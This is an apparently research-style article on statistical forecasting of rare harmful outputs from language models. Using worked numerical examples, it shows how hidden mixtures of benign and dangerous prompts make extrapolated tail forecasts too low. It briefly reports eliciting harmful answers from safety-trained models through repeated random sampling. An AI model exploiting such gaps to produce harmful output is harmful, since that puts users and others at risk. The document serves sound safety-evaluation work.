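# Hidden mixtures inside prompt categories and their effect on forecasts of rare AI failures

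## Forecasting rare failures from a limited set of prompts

Before releasing a language model, developers run it on a limited set of prompts (the inputs users type) and look for outputs it should never give, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A model that passes may still fail after release, because users send far more prompts than developers can test. Some researchers therefore try to forecast rare failures by measuring how close each test prompt comes to causing one, then extrapolating from the worst test prompts to the worst prompts users will send after release.

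The extrapolation relies on the highest scores following a regular pattern, but a rare kind of prompt may follow a different pattern from the common ones. Sorting prompts into categories and forecasting each category separately helps only if the categories separate those kinds. A category such as "French" or "coding help" can still contain harmless and dangerous prompts that nobody has separated.

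### Why thousands of prompts are not enough

*Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's short web summary of its research on the problem, contrasts evaluations of thousands of examples with deployments that may process billions of queries a day. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a chat model that will probably grant a forbidden request if given the right kind of prompt, which only one prompt in a hundred million is. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of containing even one such prompt. A deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

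Counting failures in a test of n prompts doesn't help when the failure probability is far below 1/n. As Wu and Hilton (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, such a sample almost always contains no failures, and the resulting estimate of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Over ten billion prompts, the first means one expected failure and the second practically none.

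A failure can also stay hidden because language models usually sample their outputs at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal ninety-nine times and a harmful answer the hundredth. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak wording, to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took a single output per request, always choosing the most likely next token, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer when they drew 10,000 random outputs for each. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes the same effect with fewer samples. Of 4,923 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 7B had not failed in five samples, 790 produced a failure within 150. The overall rate of unsafe responses barely changed,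 from 7.50% to 7.54%.

A prompt that produces no failures in a few tries still has some probability of failing, and that probability is worth measuring.

### Elicitation probability, risk score and survival function

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, based their forecasts on the *elicitation probability* p, which is the probability that a fixed model shows the unwanted behaviour in a single sampled output for a fixed prompt. The most direct way to estimate p is to sample many outputs and count how many show the behaviour. This takes a lot of computation and often misses small probabilities. With 100 samples, the estimate is zero for most prompts whose p is well below 1%. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore used the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute with a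 single pass through the network. This substitute does not count outputs that give the same dangerous information in other words.

Elicitation probabilities span many orders of magnitude and can never exceed 1, which makes them awkward to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues transform them into a *risk score*:

ψ = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms throughout. The score rises whenever p rises, and it has no upper or lower limit. A p of one in a million gives ψ ≈ −2.6, a p of 1% gives −1.5, a p of 50% gives 0.4 and a p of 99% gives 4.6.

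The *survival function* S(t) is the share of prompts whose risk score exceeds t. Forecasting means estimating S(t) at scores higher than any in the test set. It helps to plot log S(t) against t and measure how fast the curve falls, which is called the *tail rate* (statisticians call it the hazard rate). If the tail rate is constant, the curve is a straight line, and each equal increase in t removes the same fraction of the remaining prompts.

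Jones and colleagues derive three forecasts from the top of this distribution. The first is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment prompts. The second is the chance that at least one of n prompts, sampled once each, produces the behaviour. The third is the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen level, which is S at the corresponding score. This share is the easiest to follow when several kinds of prompt are mixed, because the overall share is the average of the shares for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is.

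### The Gumbel-tail method

Suppose the test set holds 1,000 prompts. The procedure of Jones and colleagues then runs as follows.

1. Estimate p for every prompt and convert it to ψ.
2. Keep the ten highest scores and discard the rest.
3. Give each of the ten an estimated survival. Jones and colleagues do not state their rule, but Schwarzer and Niekum inferred from a published figure that the i-th highest of M scores gets i/(M + 1). The top score here gets 1/1001 and the tenth 10/1001.
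4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through the ten points by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative, and −a is the estimated tail rate.
5. Extend the line. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is where the line reaches log(1/n), which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

(Jones and colleagues print the last formula with the sign of b reversed. The version in step 5 follows from the line before it in their derivation and agrees with the one in Schwarzer and Niekum.)

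The ten points span 2.3 units on the log S axis. A forecast for one prompt in a million requires extending the line another 6.9 units, three times that span.

A straight line on the transformed scale means that −log p at the one-in-n prompt falls as a power of n. With a tail rate of 2 per unit of ψ, quadrupling the number of prompts halves −log p. If the worst prompt in 1,000 has a p of 1%, the worst in 4,000 should have a p of about 10%, and the worst in 16,000 about 32%, so a behaviour that was too rare to notice can become routine after a modest increase in traffic.

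Jones and colleagues give two reasons to expect the line to be straight. The weaker one is an analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily with the logarithm of the compute used. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so it may scale the same way. The stronger reason comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions, one of which is the Gumbel. A Gumbel variable with location μ and scale β has the survival function 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)). For large x the inner exponential is tiny, so the survival function is close to exp(−(x − μ)/β) and its logarithm is close to a straight line with slope −1/β.

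This argument doesn't show that log S stays straight over a long extrapolation. The maxima of a normal distribution also tend to the Gumbel form, yet its log S keeps bending downward, roughly like −t²/2, no matter how far into the tail one goes. A line that fits such a curve over a short range can drift away from it over a longer one. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore state that the method assumes log S stays nearly straight up to deployment scale and the test set includes the kinds of prompt that will score highest in deployment. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the forecasts were often accurate, and 86% of one set of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten across a hundredfold extrapolation, but those experiments drew test and deployment prompts from the same distribution.

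### A tail with a free shape

An analyst who doubts the straight line can fit a more flexible curve. The usual choice is the *generalized Pareto distribution*, which Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, present as the standard approximation for whatever lies above a high *threshold* u. Among the prompts that score above u, the share that scores above u + y is

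(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ > 0 sets the scale and ξ the shape. As ξ approaches zero the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), the straight line again, with tail rate 1/σ. A positive ξ makes log S flatten out, so that very high scores are more common than the line implies. A negative ξ makes the tail stop at a finite score.

Estimating the shape parameter ξ instead of fixing it at zero requires more data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, uses the standard result that the standard error of an estimated ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of observations above the threshold. Near ξ = 0, the standard error is 0.1 with a hundred such observations and 0.3 with ten. Even an error of 0.1 can change a forecast substantially. With σ = 1, the straight line (ξ = 0) puts 0.09% of the exceeding prompts more than seven units above the threshold. The figure is five times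 higher with ξ = 0.1 and about 150 times lower with ξ = −0.1. In Zhou's pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, the estimated shapes for two versions of a model differed by 0.28, but in a rerun with 30,000 they differed by only 0.009.

Zhou's larger runs also give some support for using the straight line. Toxicity scores from four open models, measured on a logit scale (which, like ψ, stretches probabilities so that they have no upper limit), had estimated shapes between −0.18 and 0.00. These scores measure the toxicity of single outputs rather than elicitation probabilities, so they are indirect evidence about ψ.

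### Pooled and stratified forecasts

Everything so far treats the test set as one heap of prompts. A *pooled forecast* fits one tail to the heap. Write q for the share of all test prompts above the threshold u, and r for the fitted tail rate. Then

pooled(t) = q · exp(−r(t − u))

A *stratified forecast* starts by sorting the prompts into *categories*, classes that the evaluator defines before fitting. Each category k gets its own threshold uₖ, its own share qₖ above that threshold and its own tail rate rₖ. The evaluator then adds the fitted survival functions in proportion to wₖ, the share of deployment traffic that belongs to category k:

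stratified(t) = Σₖ wₖ · qₖ · exp(−rₖ(t − uₖ))

Adding up the categories introduces no error, because the true survival function is the traffic-weighted sum of the categories' true survival functions, whatever the categories are. Any error must come from the weights or from the tails fitted inside the categories. This remains true if a generalized Pareto tail replaces the exponential in either formula.

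Sorting prompts into categories helps evaluators find weaknesses that a single average would hide. For example, a model may refuse less reliably in one language than in another, or behave differently when it writes code than when it gives medical advice. A random sample also often contains few or no prompts from small categories. *FailureScope* (2026), a method for diagnosing the weaknesses of language models, splits test tasks into clusters, guarantees each cluster a minimum number of tests and then allocates the remaining tests by cluster size. The weights wₖ let a forecaster over-sample small categories in the same way without distorting the overall forecast, because each category counts only for its share of the traffic.

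Jones and colleagues also sorted their prompts, in a sense, by generating them for 19 dangerous chemical and biological questions and making a separate forecast for each question. They had no need to add the forecasts up. A developer who wants one figure for mixed traffic must combine forecasts, and category averages cannot supply that figure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that models with comparable category-level scores can differ by orders of magnitude in the failures to expect at deployment scale.

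Sorting prompts into categories cannot guarantee that the prompts in a category are similar in the tail, the part that matters for forecasting rare failures. A *hidden group* is a set of prompts with its own tail that the evaluator has not separated out. It may fall within one category or span several.

### A running example

No published experiment seems to compare pooled and stratified forecasts on language-model prompts while varying the hidden mixtures inside the categories. The argument therefore has to start from a hypothetical case with invented numbers. Later calculations that use these numbers are derivations, not empirical findings.

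Let scores start at t = 0 and let the traffic consist of two groups. Benign prompts make up 99% of it and have the survival function exp(−2t). Dangerous prompts make up 1% and have exp(−t). Both tails are perfectly straight, with tail rates of 2 and 1. Over all traffic,

S(t) = 0.99 · exp(−2t) + 0.01 · exp(−t)

To connect t with probabilities, we define t = 2(ψ + 3). This only shifts and stretches the risk score, so a tail that is straight in ψ is also straight in t.

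| Score t | Risk score ψ | Elicitation probability p | Prompts that score higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | about 2 in a billion | all |
| 3 | −1.5 | about 1.1% | 1 in 339 |
| 6 | 0 | about 37% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10 | 2 | about 87% | 1 in 2.2 million |

The evaluator fits the tail at t = 3. This threshold is realistic because a test of about 3,400 prompts would have ten above it on average, which is the number the Gumbel-tail method uses. The target is t = 10, where a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour almost nine times out of ten. The same test would almost certainly contain no prompts that high, while a deployment of a billion prompts would contain about 450.

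A pooled line fitted at t = 3 gets its slope mainly from benign prompts, so it is too low at t = 10, where nearly every remaining prompt is dangerous. An evaluator who could label the two groups would fit each separately and recover both tails. Real evaluators have labels such as language and task, and each of those categories may mix benign and dangerous prompts in unknown proportions. Fitting by category might therefore correct the underestimate, preserve it or make it worse.

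## Why a hidden mixture makes a single fitted tail too low

A line fitted to pooled data can miss a rare kind of prompt even when the test set is very large. If an evaluator knows the exact height and slope of the survival function S(t) at the threshold, there is no sampling noise, and any error comes from extending a straight line beyond that point.

### How the remaining prompts change as the score rises

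Suppose the traffic consists of several groups, each with a perfectly straight tail. Group i makes up a share gᵢ of all prompts and has tail rate rᵢ, so

S(t) = Σᵢ gᵢ · exp(−rᵢt)

Call the prompts that score above t the *survivors* at t. Group i's share of the survivors is

πᵢ(t) = gᵢ · exp(−rᵢt) / S(t)

At t = 0 these are the shares of traffic. As t rises, the groups with high tail rates shrink fastest, so an increasing share of the prompts still above t comes from groups with low tail rates. Those groups are the dangerous ones because more of their prompts reach very high scores.

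The tail rate of the whole mixture is h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t). Differentiating S brings down a factor of −rᵢ in each term, which gives

h(t) = Σᵢ πᵢ(t) · rᵢ

The tail rate at t is therefore the average rate among the prompts still above t. Vaupel and Yashin call the equivalent result for death rates "the fundamental theorem of the mathematics of heterogeneity" in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*.

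The same approach shows how fast the average falls. Differentiating the shares gives πᵢ′ = πᵢ(h − rᵢ), so a group with an above-average rate loses share and a group with a below-average rate gains it. Substituting this into the derivative of h,

h′(t) = Σᵢ rᵢπᵢ(h − rᵢ) = h² − Σᵢ πᵢrᵢ²

The right-hand side is minus the variance of the rates among the survivors. The tail rate thus falls at a speed equal to that variance, and it stops falling only when all the survivors have the same rate. (Sorting prompts into categories removes only the part of the variance that lies between categories.)

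Since log S has slope −h, a falling h means that log S flattens as t rises, so it is convex. A tangent to a convex curve lies below it everywhere except the point where they touch. A least-squares line fitted to several points on the curve crosses it twice, but also lies below it beyond the last of those points.

The size of the error follows from the same quantities. If the line matches the height and slope of log S at the threshold u, the underestimation factor at t, which is true survival divided by forecast survival, is

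F = Σᵢ πᵢ(u) · exp((h(u) − rᵢ)(t − u))

The exponents average zero, and an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so F is never below 1. F grows with distance because the group with the lowest rate has a positive exponent.

The groups' tails don't need to be straight for this to happen. *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, proves that any mixture of log-convex survival functions is itself log-convex. At any point between two scores, each group's survival function is at most a weighted geometric mean of its values at those two scores, and by Hölder's inequality the same bound holds for the mixture. The proof holds for any number of groups in any proportions.

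### Aircraft failures and human mortality

Statisticians first saw this effect in data on machines and people. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted in 2000), Proschan studied the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jets. When he pooled the times between successive failures, a system seemed less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last failure, even though wear should make it more likely to fail.

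Proschan's data came from 13 planes but count as 17 systems because of major overhauls, according to Lindqvist's lecture slides, *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes Proschan's argument. He tested each system for a trend, combined the results and found no significant trend. He then tested the pooled intervals and got a p-value of 0.007 against the hypothesis that all the planes shared one constant failure rate. He attributed this to each plane having its own constant rate. The long intervals came mostly from the reliable planes, so the pooled failure rate fell even though each plane's rate stayed constant.

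*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* also reanalyses the data and confirms that the systems differed. Their relative failure rates, scaled to average 1, had a variance of about 0.11. It finds that failures also became slightly more frequent over time (p = 0.022), so constant rates were only an approximation.

In a forecast of rare AI failures, risk scores correspond to the intervals and dangerous prompts to the reliable planes. Proschan could check each plane separately because he had several intervals from it, but a prompt has only one risk score. If a pooled curve of risk scores flattens, we can't tell from the curve alone whether it comes from several groups with straight tails or from a single group whose tail flattens.

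Demographers describe the same effect with *frailty*, an unobserved multiplier on a person's risk of dying. Frail people tend to die younger, so the survivors at each age are less frail on average than the original population. *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979) developed life tables that allow for this. It concluded that standard methods overestimate current life expectancy and underestimate how fast individuals age. Calculations from Swedish data suggested that these errors could be important, especially in old age.

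### The running example worked through

With 99% benign prompts (tail rate 2) and 1% dangerous ones (tail rate 1), the calculation for the running example goes as follows.

1. The share of traffic that is benign and scores above t = 3 is 0.99 · exp(−6) ≈ 0.002454. The dangerous share is 0.01 · exp(−3) ≈ 0.000498. Together they make 0.002952.
2. Dangerous prompts are 0.000498/0.002952 ≈ 17% of the survivors.
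3. The tail rate is 0.831 · 2 + 0.169 · 1 ≈ 1.83.
4. The line from t = 3 to t = 10 gives a forecast of 0.002952 · exp(−1.8313 · 7) ≈ 8.0 × 10⁻⁹.
5. The true survival at t = 10 is 0.99 · exp(−20) + 0.01 · exp(−10) ≈ 4.56 × 10⁻⁷.
6. The forecast is too low by a factor of 4.56 × 10⁻⁷ / 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 57.

In a deployment of a billion prompts, the evaluator would expect eight prompts above t = 10 and get about 456.

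| Score t | Dangerous share of survivors | Tail rate | True survival | Pooled forecast | Underestimation factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 17% | 1.83 | 1 in 339 | 1 in 339 | 1 |
| 6 | 80% | 1.20 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 82,000 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 125 million | 57 |
| 14 | 99.99% | 1.00 | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 190 billion | 1,600 |

The forecast is wrong by less than a factor of three at t = 6, which an evaluator might easily accept, but the same line is wrong by a factor of 1,600 at t = 14. An accurate forecast over a short distance is therefore weak evidence that the line will be accurate over a longer one.

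A hidden group causes the largest underestimate when it is too small to change the fitted slope much but large enough to dominate the survivors at the target score. The factor of 57 is close to the maximum of 58 for these two tail rates and this distance, which occurs when dangerous prompts are about 14% of the survivors at the threshold. If the dangerous group were ten times as common, it would dominate the survivors at t = 3, the fitted slope would already reflect it, and the factor would be about 6. If it were a hundred times rarer, the factor at t = 10 would be about 3, because benign prompts would still make up almost a third of the survivors there.

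The size of the error also depends on how the evaluator fits the line. The calculation above uses the slope exactly at the threshold, but a common alternative estimates the tail rate as one divided by the average amount by which scores above the threshold exceed it. With unlimited data, this method would give a rate of 1.71 and a forecast too low by a factor of about 25. That error is smaller than the one from the slope at the threshold because the method also uses scores well above t = 3, where the curve is flatter.

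Raising the threshold also helps. At t = 6, four out of five prompts that score above it are dangerous, and a line that starts there is too low by a factor of only 1.8 at t = 10. But an evaluator needs about 324,000 prompts to expect ten scores above t = 6, compared with 3,400 for t = 3. Beirlant, Maribe and colleagues (2018) explain in *Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation* that a higher threshold reduces bias but increases variance, so choosing the threshold is the main difficulty in applying these methods.

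### A free shape parameter absorbs a smooth spread of rates

The generalized Pareto distribution has a shape parameter ξ that lets log S flatten out, so it might seem to solve the problem. For one kind of mixture it solves it exactly. Suppose that instead of two groups there is a continuous range of tail rates, and that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the positive numbers. With gamma shape α and gamma rate λ, the average of exp(−rt) over all the rates is

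S(t) = (1 + t/λ)^(−α)

This is exactly a generalized Pareto tail with ξ = 1/α and σ = λ/α. Vaupel and Missov give the frailty version of this formula in *Unobserved population heterogeneity* (2014) and credit it to the 1979 paper.

The match holds at every threshold. Among prompts that score above u, the rates still follow a gamma distribution with the same α, and λ becomes λ + u. With enough data, an evaluator would therefore estimate the same ξ from any threshold and would extrapolate correctly to any higher score.

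Here ξ equals 1/α, which for a gamma distribution is the variance divided by the squared mean, so ξ measures the relative spread of the rates. If the rates have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, then ξ = 0.04. If the aircraft systems' failure rates followed a gamma distribution with the relative variance of 0.11 from the 2007 reanalysis, the distribution of intervals from a randomly chosen system would have a ξ of about 0.11.

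Other distributions of rates give different tails, even with the same mean and variance. Vaupel and Yashin compared three distributions of frailty, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. When 5% of the population was left, the survivors' average frailty had fallen to 1/400 of its starting value under the gamma distribution, 1/99 under the Weibull and about 1/8 under the log-normal. The deep tail depends on how many members have very low rates, which the mean and variance don't determine.

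*Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (Powers and Xu, 2025) shows that a smooth mixture of exponentials has a power-law tail, as a generalized Pareto with positive ξ does, only if the density of the exponentials' means falls no faster than some power. Each mean is one divided by the tail rate, so the condition requires tail rates arbitrarily close to zero. A mixture of two groups with rates 2 and 1 can't meet it, and its tail eventually becomes exponential with rate 1.

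A flexible curve still helps in the running example. A generalized Pareto tail that matches the height, slope and curvature of log S at t = 3 has ξ ≈ 0.042, and it reduces the underestimation factor at t = 10 from 57 to about 4.4. But this improvement depends on knowing ξ exactly, and with a hundred observations the standard error of the estimate is 0.1, more than twice ξ itself.

If the dangerous group is much smaller, even knowing the curve perfectly at the threshold helps little. Suppose dangerous prompts make up 0.01% of traffic instead of 1%. They are 0.2% of the survivors at t = 3, and the shape parameter that matches the curve there is only 0.0005. At t = 14, a score that one prompt in 12 billion exceeds, the straight line is too low by a factor of 118 and the generalized Pareto tail by a factor of 105. The curve barely bends at the threshold, so a free shape parameter removes little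 of the error.

### The slowest-falling tail wins in the end

However small the dangerous group is, it eventually dominates. With benign rate r_b, dangerous rate r_d and a dangerous share g of the traffic, the two groups are equally common among the survivors at

t = log((1 − g)/g) / (r_b − r_d)

Most prompts that score above the crossover are dangerous. In the running example the crossover is log 99 ≈ 4.6, which one prompt in 4,950 exceeds. Making the dangerous group a hundred times rarer moves the crossover only to 9.2. At higher scores the mixture's tail rate approaches the lower of the two groups' rates, as *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) also notes for mortality.

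A similar rule applies to groups whose tails have different generalized Pareto shapes. Haxholli and Lorenzi (2023), in *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions*, studied the prediction errors of machine learning models trained on different subsets of the data. They proved that, under some regularity conditions, if at least one of the individual error distributions has a positive tail shape, the combined errors have the largest of the individual shapes.

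The rule describes the limit of extremely high scores, which a test set may never reach. Haxholli and Lorenzi describe a population in which half the values come from a normal distribution with a large mean and half from a distribution whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite. The heavy-tailed half determines the shape of the mixture's tail. In a limited sample, though, every value from that half may be smaller than the top values from the normal half. A fit to the highest values would then describe only the normal distribution. They recommend fitting the conditional distributions separately, which is possible in their setting because they know which training set produced each error.

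The evaluator in the running example faces a milder version of this problem. A test of 3,400 prompts contains about 34 dangerous ones, but on average only 1.7 of them score above t = 3. By a Poisson approximation, about 18% of such tests would have no dangerous prompts among the scores used for the fit. The evaluator would then be extrapolating the benign tail alone, although the test set did contain dangerous prompts. (A missed group, with no prompts in the sample at all, is harder still to catch.)

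### When the straight line is too high

So far every group has had a tail that is straight or flattens out. If the groups' tails bend downward instead, a straight line can overestimate the risk. For example, if a model's elicitation probability never exceeds 30% on any prompt, the risk scores stop at a finite value, but the line continues past it and predicts prompts that don't exist.

The general formula from Vaupel and Missov covers both directions:

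slope of the mixture's tail rate = average slope of the groups' tail rates − variance of the tail rates

with the average and the variance both taken over the survivors. When each group's log S bends downward, its tail rate rises and the average slope is positive. The variance pulls the other way, and the mixture bends upward or downward according to which is larger.

A mixture's rate can also change direction as the score rises. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) analyses a mixture of an exponential distribution, whose rate is constant, and a gamma distribution whose rate increases. The mixture's rate always falls at first and eventually rises. An evaluator who saw only the falling part would expect the tail to keep flattening, and would overestimate the risk at higher scores.

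The running example can be changed to show how the two effects offset each other. Let both groups' tail rates rise by c per unit of score, so that the benign rate is 2 + ct and the dangerous rate 1 + ct. This multiplies both survival functions by the same factor, exp(−ct²/2), and so leaves the groups' shares of the survivors unchanged. The underestimation factor at t = 10, for a line that starts at t = 3, becomes

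57 · exp(−24.5c)

where 24.5 is half the square of the distance, 7.

- With c = 0.1, the forecast is still too low, by a factor of about 5.
- With c = 0.165, the two errors cancel and the forecast is correct.
- With c = 0.3, the forecast is too high by a factor of about 27.

The cancellation at c = 0.165 depends on the chosen distance, and at t = 14 the same line is too high by a factor of about 14. A straight plot near the threshold does not prove that the forecast is safe either. With c = 0.14, the average slope and the variance are equal at t = 3, so log S has no curvature there. The variance then grows as the groups become more evenly mixed, and by t = 10 the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.8.

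Some real tails may bend downward in this way, since Zhou's estimated shapes for toxicity scores were zero or negative. But a shape estimated from pooled scores reflects both the bends in the groups' own tails and the effect of mixing the groups. An estimate near zero could come from one group with a straight tail, or from several groups whose tails bend downward but combine into a nearly straight one.

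## What sorting into categories removes and what it leaves

Fitting each category separately replaces one average tail rate with several. If some categories are more dangerous than others, their fitted lines fall more slowly, which raises the forecast at high scores. But the prompts within each category still share one average rate, however different they are.

To isolate this effect, suppose again that the evaluator has unlimited data, and that every category has the same threshold u. (Small samples and unequal thresholds can overturn some of what follows.)

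### Why fitting by category cannot lower the forecast

Let hₖ be the tail rate of category k at the threshold, and let vₖ be the category's share of the survivors there. This share can be very different from its share of traffic, since a dangerous category has more prompts above u than its size suggests. For a target d units above the threshold, the two forecasts are

pooled = S(u) · exp(−hd)

stratified = S(u) · Σₖ vₖ · exp(−hₖd)

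where each fitted line is the tangent to log S at u. The tangent stands in for the regression line that Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest scores. The pooled rate h is the average rate among the survivors, so it is also the average of the category rates, h = Σₖ vₖhₖ.

If log S is convex beyond u in every category, then

pooled forecast ≤ stratified forecast ≤ true survival

This ordering is a derivation from two standard inequalities, not a result taken from a published paper. The proof goes as follows.

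1. The function exp(−xd) is convex in x. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so Σₖ vₖ · exp(−hₖd) ≥ exp(−hd). Multiplying by S(u) shows that the stratified forecast is at least as high as the pooled one.
2. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so the true survival in category k at the target is at least Sₖ(u) · exp(−hₖd). Weighting by traffic and adding up the categories shows that the true survival is at least as high as the stratified forecast.

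The gap in step 1 can be large. If half the survivors are in a category with rate 1 and half are in a category with rate 2, the average rate is 1.5. Seven units further out, extending a separate line for each category gives a total about 17 times as large as extending a single line with the average rate.

The two forecasts agree only if every category has the same tail rate at the threshold. The stratified forecast is exact only if log S is linear from the threshold to the target in every category.

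Any mixture of groups with straight or flattening tails meets the convexity condition, so every category does too, wherever its boundaries lie. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know what the hidden groups are.

Under these conditions, even badly drawn categories can't make the underestimate worse. Sorting prompts by their first letter, for example, would do no worse than a pooled fit. Splitting a category further can't lower the forecast either, because step 1 also applies within the category. Fitting every combination of language and task is therefore at least as good as fitting by language alone or by task alone. The proof doesn't show which of those two is better, because neither set of categories subdivides the other.

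The ordering holds less generally for other ways of fitting the line. Suppose the evaluator estimates each tail rate as one divided by the average excess over the threshold. The pooled average excess is then the average of the category excesses. If d is the target's distance above the threshold, exp(−d/m) is convex in the excess m only when m is below d/2. The stratified forecast is therefore guaranteed to be at least as high as the pooled one only if d is more than twice the largest average excess. In the running example, the average excesses are 0.5 for benign prompts and 1 for dangerous ones, so the stratified forecast is higher at a distance of seven units. A line fitted this way also starts out above a flattening tail and crosses it only farther out.

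A similar inequality between pooled and stratified forecasts appears in demography. If the death rate from each cause falls by a fixed percentage a year, total mortality is a sum of exponentials in time, just as S(t) is a sum of exponentials in the score. Oeppen, in *Coherent forecasting of multiple-decrement life tables*, credits John Wilmoth with showing in 1995 that forecasts by cause of death are more pessimistic than forecasts of total mortality. Demographers don't conclude from this that the higher forecast is better. *Modelling cause of death mortality and the impact of cause elimination* lists forecasting each cause in isolation and then adding up the results as a limitation of this approach.

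### When category tails bend downward

Whether the higher forecast is more accurate depends on the shape of the category tails. Suppose log S bends downward in every category, so that each tail is lighter than an exponential. The stratified forecast is still at least as high as the pooled one, because Jensen's inequality uses only the slopes at the threshold. But each tangent now lies above its curve, so the stratified forecast is too high. The pooled forecast may be too low, too high or correct.

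When both tail rates in the running example rise by c per unit of score and the categories are pure, one for benign prompts and one for dangerous ones, each tangent overshoots its own tail by a factor of exp(24.5c) at t = 10.

| Rise in tail rate per unit, c | Pooled forecast at t = 10 | Forecast with pure categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 57 times too low | correct |
| 0.1 | 5 times too low | 12 times too high |
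| 0.165 | correct | 57 times too high |
| 0.3 | 27 times too high | 1,600 times too high |

At c = 0.165, the error from mixing the groups and the error from the bend cancel, so the forecast is correct. Perfect labels remove only the mixing error, which makes the forecast 57 times too high.

An evaluator who sorts the prompts and sees the forecast rise can't tell from the rise alone whether the forecast has moved towards the true value or past it. Overestimating is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but an overestimate by a factor of 1,600 could lead the developer to withhold a model that is safe enough. An evaluator could fit a curve instead of a straight line in each category, but would then have to estimate a shape parameter from that category's data alone.

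### Splitting the variance of the tail rates

When the hidden groups have straight tails, the variance of their rates among the survivors gives a rough measure of how much a set of categories can help. It splits exactly into two parts:

V = Σₖ vₖ(hₖ − h)² + Σₖ vₖVₖ

where Vₖ is the variance of the rates among the survivors in category k. The first sum measures how much the categories' average rates differ from one another, and the second how much rates vary inside the categories.

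Define the *log error* of a forecast as the logarithm of its underestimation factor. For the pooled forecast this is the logarithm of the average of exp((h − r)d), where r is the tail rate of a survivor's group. The exponent averages zero, and for small exponents the logarithm of such an average is about half the variance of the exponent. The pooled log error is therefore about

Vd²/2

Applying the same approximation to the category rates shows that sorting removes a log error of about d²/2 times the variance between categories and leaves about d²/2 times the variance within them. To second order, then, the share of the log error that sorting removes equals the between-category share of the variance.

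Vaupel and Yashin note that standard methods treat all members of a population or subpopulation of a given age as facing the same chance of death. Dividing people by sex or race only moves this assumption inside each subpopulation, and fitting one line to a category of prompts does the same.

In the running example, dangerous prompts are 16.9% of the survivors at t = 3 and the two rates differ by 1, so the variance is 0.169 · 0.831 ≈ 0.140. Over seven units the approximation gives a log error of 0.140 · 24.5 ≈ 3.4, or a factor of 31. The true log error is 4.04, a factor of 57. The approximation underestimates the error because a minority of the survivors has a rate far below the average, and this skew adds to the error at long distances.

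### Four ways to sort the same traffic

All four cases use the running example's traffic, with the threshold at t = 3 and the target at t = 10, and differ only in their categories.

**Categories unrelated to danger.** Suppose the evaluator sorts prompts by length, and 1% of the prompts in every length category are dangerous. Every category then has the same mixture and the same tail rate, 1.83. None of the variance lies between categories, so the stratified forecast equals the pooled one. The underestimation factor stays at 57 no matter how many categories there are.

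Half of the traffic is entirely benign. The other half contains 49 benign prompts for every dangerous one.

1. The benign half has 0.5 · exp(−6) ≈ 0.001239 of all prompts above the threshold, with a tail rate of 2.
2. The mixed half has 0.49 · exp(−6) + 0.01 · exp(−3) ≈ 0.001712 of all prompts above the threshold.
3. Dangerous prompts are 29% of the survivors in the mixed half, so its tail rate is 2 − 0.291 ≈ 1.709.
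4. The two lines give 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.001712 · exp(−1.709 · 7) ≈ 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ at t = 10, which add up to 1.19 × 10⁻⁸.
5. True survival is 4.56 × 10⁻⁷, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 38.

The evaluator now knows that half the traffic contains no dangerous prompts, yet the forecast hardly improves. For a deployment of a billion prompts, the predicted number above t = 10 rises from 8 to 12, while the true number is about 456. Removing half of the benign prompts only doubles the concentration of dangerous ones in the remaining traffic, from 1% to 2%, and benign prompts still determine most of that traffic's slope.

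The between-category variance is 0.42 · 0.58 · 0.291² ≈ 0.0206, where 0.42 and 0.58 are the two halves' shares of the survivors. This is 15% of the total variance, so the approximation predicts that sorting removes 15% of the log error, but the log error falls by only 10%, from 4.04 to 3.64. Sorting removes a smaller share because the skew that raises the whole error above the approximation adds almost nothing to the difference between the halves. The reduction is close to 15% for very short extrapolations, falls to 9% about four units above the threshold and then slowly climbs back towards 15%.

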